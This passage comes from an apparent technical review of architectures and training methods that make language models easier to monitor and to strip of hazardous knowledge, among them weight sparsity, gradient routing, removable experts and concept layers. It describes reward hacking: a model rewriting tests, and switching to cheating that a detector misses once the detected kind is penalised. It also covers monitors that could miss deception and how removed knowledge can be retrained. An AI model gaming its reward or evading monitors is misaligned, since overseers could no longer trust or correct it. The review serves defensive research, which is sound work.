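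NextLat is less helpful for choosing a read-out point because its loss acts on the final layer. In a standard transformer, the final activation goes only to the unembedding, and later tokens attend to the layers below. Any content in that activation beyond the next-token prediction has no further effect on the model's computation. The lower layers must compute that content, and later tokens can use their results, but the loss doesn't determine which layer makes it readable. A developer who wanted a belief state at layer 16 would have to apply the loss there.

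In an informal toy experiment, small transformers had to track their position on a hidden grid. Training them to predict ahead raised a linear probe's success in reading the exact position from about 0.71 to about 0.95. NextLat did no better than multi-token prediction there, so the gain seems to come from predicting ahead in general.

Such results need a comparison with an untrained model. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trained transformers on artificial sequences for which the ideal belief state is known. Linear probes explained 93% of the variation in that state in the easiest setting and 78% in the hardest. But probes on an untrained transformer did about as well, and so did a method that saw only the last four tokens, so most of what the probes read was already available in the input.

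Predicting ahead also preserves only what affects the future text. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that multi-token prediction pulls together the activations of different histories that lead to the same continuation. This suits tracking a position on a map, because the route taken there doesn't matter. But it could make deception harder to detect. A model that gives a wrong answer by mistake and one that gives it deliberately may write the same words for a long time, and this training would tend to erase the difference between their activations. Predict-ahead targets are therefore much better suited to facts a model must track to do its task, such as whether the user has approved an action, than to hidden intentions.

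A label-free target can also tie readable content to what the model does. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for writing reasoning that carries information about its answer. They sample several pairs of reasoning z and output o for the same prompt x, and the reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) · [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (average over k of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

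Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the only other sampled reasoning. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the answer is equally likely after both, the reasoning made no difference and the reward is 0. A penalty for changing how the model gets from a given piece of reasoning to an answer discourages it from inventing a private code.

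Anwar and colleagues' training affects written reasoning directly and activations only indirectly, yet activation probes also became better at predicting unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks. The training used no labels for unsafe behaviour and no feedback from a monitor. It does not let a developer choose the layer, but unlike RECAP's heads, it rewards content only when the answer depends on it.

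## Weight-sparse transformers: fewer connections, smaller circuits

RECAP made content readable at a chosen layer, but the model hardly used it. Weight-sparse training instead limits how many connections a model can have, so that researchers can trace which parts an answer depends on. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code with up to 99.9% of their weights set to zero. (Oskin's "sparse" rotation is unrelated, since it only swaps coordinates and flips signs.)

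### How training forces weights to zero

In a dense (ordinary) transformer, nearly all weights are nonzero, so each MLP neuron reads from and writes to nearly every coordinate of the residual stream. Many researchers think these dense connections let models store more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons that also help represent other concepts. This is called superposition, and it makes single neurons hard to interpret.

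Gao and colleagues used the ordinary language-modelling loss, but after every training step they kept only the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two, a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −1.2, 0.01 and 0.2 would keep only 0.9 and −1.2. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can return if it grows large enough to displace another. The limit starts at the full number of weights and usually falls over the first half of training. Spreading a concept over many neurons uses more of the limited connections, so training favours keeping it in a few places.

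Sparsity also ties the model to particular coordinates. Oskin's models performed equally well in any coordinate system because a dense network can absorb a rotation into its weights. In a sparse network, most rotations would make more weights nonzero than the limit allows. A single coordinate of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call a channel, can therefore have its own meaning, but the developer doesn't choose which channel gets which meaning.

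### Finding and testing a circuit

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Gao and colleagues describe it as a graph whose nodes are neurons, single coordinates inside attention, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes. For example, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

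They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave each node a switch mᵢ, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes:

xᵢ → mᵢ · xᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) · μᵢ

Here xᵢ is the node's activation and μᵢ is its average over the training data. Freezing a node at its average, known as mean ablation, removes whatever the node carries about the current input but keeps its typical level. An optimiser then searches for the switches that minimise

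task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

The constant c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The standard target was a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

The circuits that Gao and colleagues found passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. The model still performed each task when every node outside the task's circuit was frozen, and it failed when only the nodes inside the circuit were frozen.

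### How one model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a single quote must close with a single quote, and likewise for double quotes. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. At the opening quote, two neurons in the layer 0 MLP process the token. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 looks for tokens where the first neuron's signal is high, which leads it to the opening quote.
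3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the current position. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a single quote.

In this circuit, a probe could read the type of quote at the opening quote's token from layer 0 onward. The circuit supplies this information at the end of the string, where the model makes its choice, only at layer 10, so a probe at layer 5 would have to read the opening quote's token.

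Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head in layer 2 averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one channel, and a head in layer 4 checks whether that average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the list gets longer, so two open brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. A probe on that channel would make the same mistake as the model, so it would be useful for predicting what the model will do but not for finding out how deeply the list is really nested.

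### Smaller circuits at a very high price

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than in the dense one. The paper mainly measures circuit size by the number of edges, which somewhat favours sparse models because they have few edges between any given set of nodes. Counting nodes avoids this problem. Drori (2026), *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes in a replication on simple English stories and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and only modestly smaller ones.

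At a fixed width, allowing a model fewer nonzero weights makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both circuit size and predictions, since the same number of connections can be arranged in more ways and each neuron has fewer of them. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits this clear in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

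Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because scattered nonzero weights don't fit the dense blocks of numbers that chips multiply fastest. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Weight sparsity is therefore a way to study models, but not a realistic way to build a commercial model that is easy to monitor. RECAP's best configuration, by comparison, raised perplexity by about 1%.

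*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, written by one of the paper's authors, describes the need to pretrain a special model as a downside, which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

### Whether the circuits match the full model

Drori's replication also casts doubt on the circuits themselves. In one test, Drori replaced the right answers in a pronoun task with nonsense, so that the correct word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned the task. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Freezing a node changes the signals that reach the rest of the network, so choosing which of thousands of nodes to freeze can create a mechanism that the full model doesn't have.

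Another test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. The full model was right 89% of the time when the names differed in gender and 81% when both had the same gender. Drori pruned it 100 times using only sentences with names of different genders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always failed when the genders matched. They had apparently learned to choose the opposite of the second name's gender, a rule the full model can't have been relying on.

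Some nodes also played different roles in the pruned and full models. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but its activation in the full model didn't predict whether a sentence was a question. A developer who used the pruned circuit to place a probe there would be monitoring a signal that the full model doesn't produce at that node. Any read-out point chosen from a pruned circuit needs a fresh probe on the full model.

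Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. The experiments mostly set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but, Drori acknowledges, perhaps less faithful ones. The original paper's necessity test offers some protection against unfaithful circuits, since removing a circuit that the full model doesn't use should do little harm. But a circuit can contain nodes that the model needs and still misrepresent how the model uses them.

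Comparisons between models also depend on the method used. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse models of about 416 million parameters to predict steps in simple proofs. The circuits of a dense model and a 75% sparse one seemed to share many attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

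### Interpreting single weights

One way to avoid pruning is to study weights one at a time in the full model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule f, they restored the weight only where the rule held and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

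recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE_∅ − CE₀)

CE₀ is the loss of the intact model, CE_∅ the loss without the weight, and CE_f the loss with the weight restored where the rule holds. They then restored the weight only where the rule did not hold, which gives a second figure, the inverse. A good rule has a high recovery and a low inverse:

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004 nats. If restoring it only where the rule holds leaves a rise of 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.00038, the inverse is 0.05, so the score is 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule held at no more than half of all positions and scored at least 0.75. The strictest version of the test required the rule to work reliably on ten more text samples.

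| Model | Weights that passed the strictest test |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed.

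These results are good evidence that sparse training changes the model itself, not only what pruning finds in it. But a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes, and nearly all the rules depend on one to three neighbouring tokens. Deception can't be recognised from so few tokens, so this method is unlikely to detect it from single weights.

### Bridges to dense models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways around the inefficiency of sparse models. One is to develop more efficient training methods, and the other is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on the second with bridges, which translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained to imitate it.

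There is a bridge before each attention step and each MLP. Its encoder fᵢ turns the dense activation dᵢ into an estimate of the sparse activation sᵢ, and its decoder gᵢ does the reverse. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the loss is

L = L_LM + Σᵢ [error(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ) + D_KL(p ‖ pᵢ) + D_KL(p ‖ qᵢ)]

L_LM is the sparse model's ordinary language-modelling loss, and p is the dense model's prediction. pᵢ is the prediction when the dense model runs up to point i, the encoder translates its activation, and the sparse model finishes. qᵢ is the prediction when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. The last two terms therefore reward bridges that let either model continue the other's computation without changing the prediction.

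Gao and colleagues tested bridges on two four-layer models. Using a string that opened with a double quote, they set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its single-quote value and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests are more informative than a probe's accuracy because they show that the dense model uses the direction the bridge found. But they cover only two hand-picked channels in a very small model.

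A bridge could also provide a monitoring probe. An encoder multiplies the dense activation x by a matrix and then keeps only the largest results. Before that last step, its estimate for one sparse channel is w · x, where w is the matrix row for that channel. This is a linear probe on the dense model. Researchers would choose the channel by tracing a circuit instead of collecting labelled examples. Running the probe would take almost no computation, so most of the computation for the sparse model would go into training it.

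To reduce the compute needed, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as deception or refusal. To help monitor a deployed model, the sparse model would have to reproduce the dense model's computation on the rare inputs that matter, not only on average. Because deception is rare in training text, a bridge could miss it entirely with hardly any increase in loss. The sparse model would also have to reach its answers by the same steps as the dense model. Training it to match activations and predictions encourages this but doesn't guarantee it. Developers would need to check the bridge again after each update to the dense model. The resulting monitor would also have to outperform an ordinary probe fitted to the same activations, since the probe takes far less compute to make. Even a perfect bridge would leave the dense model unchanged,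 so it could help a developer find a read-out point but wouldn't let them choose where the dense model puts it.

A newer method avoids training a second model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. Researchers can switch these units on and off, as in pruning. When Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix, the method needed less than 1% of the data that rival methods used to match the original model equally well. It worked on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, which is far larger than any of the weight-sparse models, and on all the attention and MLP matrices of the small GPT-2 after some further training. The tests were still simple tasks,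 such as choosing the right pronoun.

### Adding a sparse autoencoder to the training loss

A developer can also make activations easier to decompose into features without removing any weights. Sparse-autoencoder regularisation trains a sparse autoencoder at each layer alongside the model and adds the autoencoders' losses to the model's own. Training then favours activations that a few features can describe. Each autoencoder's loss has one term for errors in reconstructing the activation and one for the number or strength of the features it uses. The model could reduce the reconstruction error by shrinking its activations, so the method divides the error by their size.

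In an informal experiment, a four-layer model with activations of only 64 numbers learned to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. Across ten pairs of regularised and ordinary models, new autoencoders fitted after training generally reconstructed the regularised models' activations better when the autoencoders for both used about 50 features, though one layer gave mixed results. The regularised models also predicted text slightly better, perhaps because the extra terms reduced overfitting to such a small dataset.

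The experiment didn't use probes, and Dingeto's work gives a reason to use them. A target of the same kind as an autoencoder's reconstruction error led Dingeto's model to discard content without any change in perplexity. A rarely used signal of deception could be among the first content a model discards.

### What sparsity does for a probe

Weight-sparse training applies the same limit at every depth, so it doesn't favour any particular layer for computing a given piece of content. The quote circuit uses layers 0 and 10, the bracket circuit uses layers 2 and 4, and a circuit that tracks a variable's type uses layers 4 and 6. Researchers found these layers only by tracing the circuits after training. To choose the layer, a developer would have to add something else, such as RECAP's heads or a concept layer.

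Sparsity could still make content easier to read at whatever layer it appears. No published study seems to have tested this by fitting the same probes to a weight-sparse model and a matched dense one. Drori's pair of models would allow this comparison for simple content, such as the gender of a name, but models trained on children's stories or Python code are unlikely to represent anything like deception.

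The closest supporting evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP into many smaller networks (experts) and use only a few of them for each token. This differs from weight sparsity because most of the weights are nonzero. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of LaTeX code, using probes that read only k neurons. With a single neuron, probes on experts often scored almost perfectly, while probes on dense models did poorly. The advantage was greater in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time, and it shrank as k rose to 64. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) also reports an advantage for experts on concepts related to personalisation.

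The comparison somewhat favors experts, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the model sent to it and chose the best expert from a large number. The results also have little bearing on ordinary monitoring, because a normal probe reads thousands of coordinates and can combine a concept's scattered parts. Concentrating a concept in one neuron mainly helps someone who wants to find the concept without labels.

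Removing weights from a finished model seems to make probes worse. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and fitted new probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. On every dataset, these probes were less accurate than those on the original model. True and false statements remained easiest to separate at around layers 10 to 15 at every level of pruning tested. Training with sparse weights may not have the same effect as pruning, since a model trained that way can adapt to having fewer weights.

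## Gradient masking: choosing which parameters learn the dangerous material

Gradient routing gives the developer some choice over what each connection does, which weight-sparse training does not. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a way to decide which parameters learn from which data. For example, a developer can let only a small group of neurons learn from text about virology, then delete those neurons to remove much of the network's knowledge of virology. The method controls which parameters hold the knowledge, but not the layer at which a probe can read it.

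### One training step

For each training example, the model makes a prediction, and training then computes a gradient for each parameter. The gradient measures how changing that parameter would change the error. Gradient routing leaves the prediction unchanged but multiplies some of the gradients by a mask, usually 0 or 1, that depends on the example's label.

Suppose a model has one retained neuron and one removable neuron, and adds their outputs:

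ŷ = w_keep · x + w_cut · x

The loss is ½(ŷ − y)². The weights start at 0.5 and 0.1. A hazardous example has input x = 2 and correct answer y = 2. The prediction is 1.2, which is 0.8 too low, so the gradient for each weight is −0.8 × 2 = −1.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step raises both weights by 0.16. A routed step sets the gradient for w_keep to zero.

| | w_keep | w_cut | Prediction | Prediction with the removable neuron deleted |
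|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| After an ordinary step | 0.66 | 0.26 | 1.84 | 1.32 |
| After a routed step | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.52 | 1.00 |

Both steps improve the full model, but after the routed step, deleting the removable neuron also deletes everything the model learned from the example.

Routing has an advantage over leaving hazardous text out of training when some of that text is unlabelled. Suppose the same example comes up again without a label, so it updates both weights. After the routed step, the prediction is only 0.48 too low, and w_keep rises by 0.096. If the developer had filtered out the labelled copy instead, the unlabelled one would have raised w_keep by the full 0.16. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the removable neurons handle a topic, they reduce the error on related text, so the rest of the network learns less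 from it.

In their largest test, they used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons did more damage to ordinary web text, where the loss rose by 1.94 nats, than to virology text, where it rose by 1.69. The intended difference appeared only after they briefly trained the model on web text to repair the damage and then retrained it on two virology documents. The loss was then 0.18 nats above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text.

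### What selective gradient masking changes

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, that also prepares the model for the deletion. In every layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons as removable. They then divided the training text into three groups.

| Text | Prediction (forward pass) | Learning (backward pass) | Parameters that learn |
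|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All parameters take part | Gradients of retained parameters set to 0 | Removable |
| Labelled ordinary | Removable parameters set to 0 | Normal | Retained |
| Unlabelled | All parameters take part | Normal | Both |

The forward mask on ordinary text trains the retained parameters to work without the parameters that will be deleted, so deletion does less damage. Most of the text is unlabelled, which allows absorption.

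The other change is in what the backward mask covers. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, replacing an activation a with

a′ = m · a + (1 − m) · sg(a)

Here sg means that training treats the value as a constant. The output equals a whether m is 0 or 1, but when m is 0, no gradient passes back through it. Masking the activation therefore protects the weights that produce it but not the later weights that take it as input. In the example, suppose the retained neuron's output is also multiplied by a weight v, which starts at 1. Masking the activation keeps w_keep at 0.5, but the gradient for v is the error times the activation, or −0.8 × 1, so v rises to 1.08. With the removable neuron deleted, the prediction is 1.08 instead of 1.00, so the retained parameters have learned some of the hazardous example.

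Selective gradient masking computes every gradient normally, then sets the gradients of all retained parameters, including v, to zero. This also interferes less with learning than blocking an activation, which changes the gradients that reach the layers below it.

### Wrong labels and leakage

To test what happens when labels are missing, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left part of the Spanish text unlabelled and measured how much Spanish remained after deletion. Leakage is

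leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of those two Spanish token counts, about 0.007. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

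Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but these models are tiny by current standards, and Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two share few words.

Biology is a harder case because articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some of it. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using an automatic classifier to label biology articles. At the same loss on general topics, the masked model was worse at biology than a model trained without the biology articles. It was also worse at biology than a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science, even though the masked model had learned from the articles on the last three subjects.

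On Wikipedia, the method made the model moderately worse on general topics, where its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. The effect looked larger in the language test. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model ended up about as good at English as a filtered model was after 80% of its training.

The removal was hard to reverse. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other text, the masked model and the model trained with the stricter filter both needed 350 steps to regain an ordinary model's loss on biology. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, needed only 50. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as many as the original training set contained, so an attacker would have to teach the model much of the subject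 again. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to someone who puts the missing information in the prompt.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each hazardous field got its own small module in every MLP, so a developer could switch virology on for one customer and cybersecurity for another. In a test with an 800-million-parameter model, half the training data had no labels. With its modules off, this model predicted text in the restricted fields as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data matched an ordinary model at 85%. In larger models, switching off a module removed more knowledge of its field, relative to what an ordinary model learned. Roland and colleagues did not test whether later training, such as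 reinforcement learning, would undo the separation.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

These methods require training from scratch, which rules them out for models that already exist. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a small matrix called the router scores the experts (the smaller networks within each MLP) for every token. The layer's output is

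y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), over the K experts with the highest scores

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the weights gᵢ(x) come from the scores and sum to 1. If K is 2 and four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the layer uses the first two, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

The method, REX, starts by adding eight removable experts to every layer, copied from the experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text. REX also scales down the originals to weaken the knowledge they hold. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts. General text updates only the old ones, and the new experts are blocked from taking part when the model processes it. Two extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them. Jin and colleagues then remove the new experts and use a light version of RMU to clean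 up the rest.

REX was tested on three open models of roughly 26 to 35 billion parameters, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge for which guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, excluding the life-science portions.

| Biology questions correct (%) | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
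|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts removed, no clean-up | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Clean-up alone, without REX | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts removed, then clean-up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Clean-up alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| New experts removed, clean-up, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Clean-up, fine-tuning with the new experts in place, then removal | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

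Removing the experts alone leaves most of the hazardous knowledge in the model, and much of the reduction before fine-tuning comes from the clean-up. The experts matter more during fine-tuning. If they are left in place, they absorb much of the hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model, and the developer can then remove them.

The paper's main results come from the last row, where the developer fine-tunes the model before release. The row above is closer to what happens when someone downloads the public model and fine-tunes it. Qwen3.5's accuracy then climbs from 32% back to 63%, even though the fine-tuning data leaves out life science. REX still does better than RMU alone in that case, but it protects open models less than you would expect from the main results.

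Removal and clean-up also reduce ordinary ability somewhat. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Ten biology and health subjects make up only 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop across the three models.

### Activity in the removable parameters as a signal

All these methods are designed for removal, but a developer could instead keep the removable parameters and monitor their activity. Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activity in a module could indicate when a model is using a particular capability. No published study seems to have built and tested such a monitor for knowledge deliberately confined to certain parameters.

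An ordinary probe can already detect easily that a conversation is about viruses, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Expert activation would be a useful additional signal because, if the model's knowledge of virology sits only in certain experts, the model can't draw on that knowledge without activating them.

The best available evidence comes from REX. Jin and colleagues measured the share of the router's weight that goes to the new experts. On hazardous biology text, this share rose from 17–27% before training to 65–76% after it. On cybersecurity text, where there was less training data, it reached only 35–47%. On general text, it was at most about 20%.

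With a gap this large, a monitor could probably recognise long passages about hazardous biology. But the figures are averages, so they don't give a false alarm rate, and the comparison was with general web text rather than harmless biology. The losses in biology and health subjects suggest that the removable experts also hold ordinary biology. If so, a medical student's questions would activate them too, and the monitor would detect the subject rather than the intent.

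It could also miss hazardous use. After fine-tuning, Intern-S2 answered 79% of the biology questions correctly with the new experts and 55% without them, so more than half of its accuracy above chance no longer depended on them. The router normally sends such questions to the new experts, but this isn't guaranteed.

Ordinary experts seem to give a weaker signal. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) finds that Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model, uses mostly the same experts for harmful and benign prompts, with only modest differences in how often it uses each one. However, *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) cites earlier work that detected harmful behaviour from routing in standard models.

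The other designs would need different monitors. Roland and colleagues' modules have no router, because the operator decides which ones to switch on. A monitor could compare the model's predictions when a module is on and when it is off, though this would take extra computation. Roland and colleagues found that switching off a module mainly hurts predictions of a few specialised tokens, so the comparison might show where the model relies on the module.

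Gradient routing can also create a place for a probe to read. In layers 6 to 18 of a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues restricted gradients from positions where the next token was "California" to the first coordinate of the residual stream. That coordinate came to represent California and, less strongly, other American states, although they had routed only that word. Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California, so the model was using it. They did not test how well a monitor could detect the topic by reading the coordinate, but a linear probe there would need only one nonzero weight.

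### Knowledge of a topic and the disposition to deceive

A monitor for deception would need a way to confine deception, which is harder than confining biology, mainly because deception has no exact labels, as with RECAP's heads. A classifier can recognise a biology article from its words, and absorption can make up for some of its mistakes, but with deception the developer often can't tell which examples to route. Deception also relies on abilities the model needs elsewhere, such as predicting what another person believes, which is part of teaching, negotiating and writing fiction. Confining that ability would either weaken ordinary conversation or produce a module that is active most of the time.

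Watts and Sokol expect the same difficulty. They propose a model with labelled experts for deception, long-term planning and evading detection, alongside modules for virology and cyberattacks, and a monitor that raises an alarm when both kinds are unusually active at once. They acknowledge that deception experts may also be active for innocent reasons, such as checking whether an online claim is true. The combination should be rarer than either part, though a novelist plotting a thriller about an outbreak might still trigger the alarm. Watts and Sokol describe experiments to test the design but have not run them.

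Cloud and colleagues distinguish the abilities a behaviour requires from the disposition to engage in it, and guess that the disposition is easier to confine. Defending a computer system and attacking it take many of the same skills, but a separate part of the network might determine when the model attacks. They expect problems when that part is deleted, because the remaining parts have to handle situations it used to control. A monitor would avoid these problems because it doesn't delete anything.

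There is now some evidence for their guess. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) confined reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating. They added retained and removable neurons to every MLP of Qwen3-8B and trained it on arithmetic puzzles in code, where it could cheat by rewriting the test. A simple detector recognised one form of cheating and missed two others. When the detector flagged an attempt, only the removable neurons learned from that attempt. Flagging didn't change the reward, so the model had no incentive to hide its cheating from the detector.

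The full model learned to cheat in up to 38% of attempts. With the removable neurons deleted, it cheated in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before this training. When Ward and colleagues instead penalised attempts that a detector flagged, the model switched to a form of cheating the detector missed and used it about 26% of the time.

The full model never learned the forms of cheating that the detector misses, so this test doesn't show whether routing confines them. Better evidence comes from six toy tasks with a much smaller model, which learned undetected forms in some of the tasks. Deletion suppressed these too, but Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence that absorption was responsible. In exploratory tests, they did not see the clear separation in gradients that Shilov and colleagues had found with Spanish.

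The removable neurons also seem to have learned a fairly narrow kind of cheating. On programming problems presented in almost the same format, the full model cheated in 40% of attempts, compared with 12% for the original model, and deleting the neurons reduced this to 10%. In four of five formats that differed more, the full model cheated about as often as the original. A monitor watching these neurons might miss cheating in an unfamiliar setting, although nobody has measured their activity in such settings.

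Reward hacking is also easier to label than most deception, because a program can check whether the model changed a test. The results suggest that a disposition can be confined when a developer can reliably detect some instances of it. For deception, a developer would first need a detector that catches enough real cases to train the removable parameters, and a probe is one of the few candidates.

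## A concept layer built into the model

Gradient routing confines knowledge to chosen parameters but mostly does not specify where a monitor should read. A concept bottleneck builds that location into the architecture. It is a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept, such as "law" or "humour", and the model computes its output from the units' values. A monitor can read these values without fitting a probe.

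### Encoder and predictor

Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for models that classify inputs. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe it as two functions in sequence:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

The encoder g turns the input x into concept values c, and the predictor f computes the output y from those values alone. Each training example needs labels for both the right output and the concepts present.

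If f is linear, anyone can read off what each concept contributed. Suppose a model with two concepts scores the word "court" as 3 × law − 1 × humour. For a passage with values of 0.9 for law and 0.2 for humour, law contributes 2.7 and humour −0.2, so the score is 2.5. Setting law to zero would lower the score by exactly 2.7.

A strict bottleneck discards everything the list of concepts leaves out, which tends to reduce accuracy. The drop would be severe in a language model, since no list covers everything that affects the next word. Hybrid designs therefore add an unlabeled side channel z, so that y = f(c, z). This recovers accuracy but also lets the model bypass the named concepts.

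### When a value carries more than its name

Even without a side channel, a model can encode information in the concept values that the concept names don't describe, which is called concept leakage. Suppose a unit named "sports" takes the value 0.90 for articles about male athletes and 0.95 for articles about female athletes. A monitor would report "sports" in both cases. But if the predictor scores "she" over "he" as 100 × sports − 92.5, a value of 0.90 gives "he" a probability of 92%, and a value of 0.95 gives "she" a probability of 92%. The contribution of "sports" is still correct, since changing its value would change the pronoun, but the unit also carries information about gender, which its name doesn't indicate.

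In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues showed experimentally that the values concept models learn carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. The obvious remedies did not fully prevent this.

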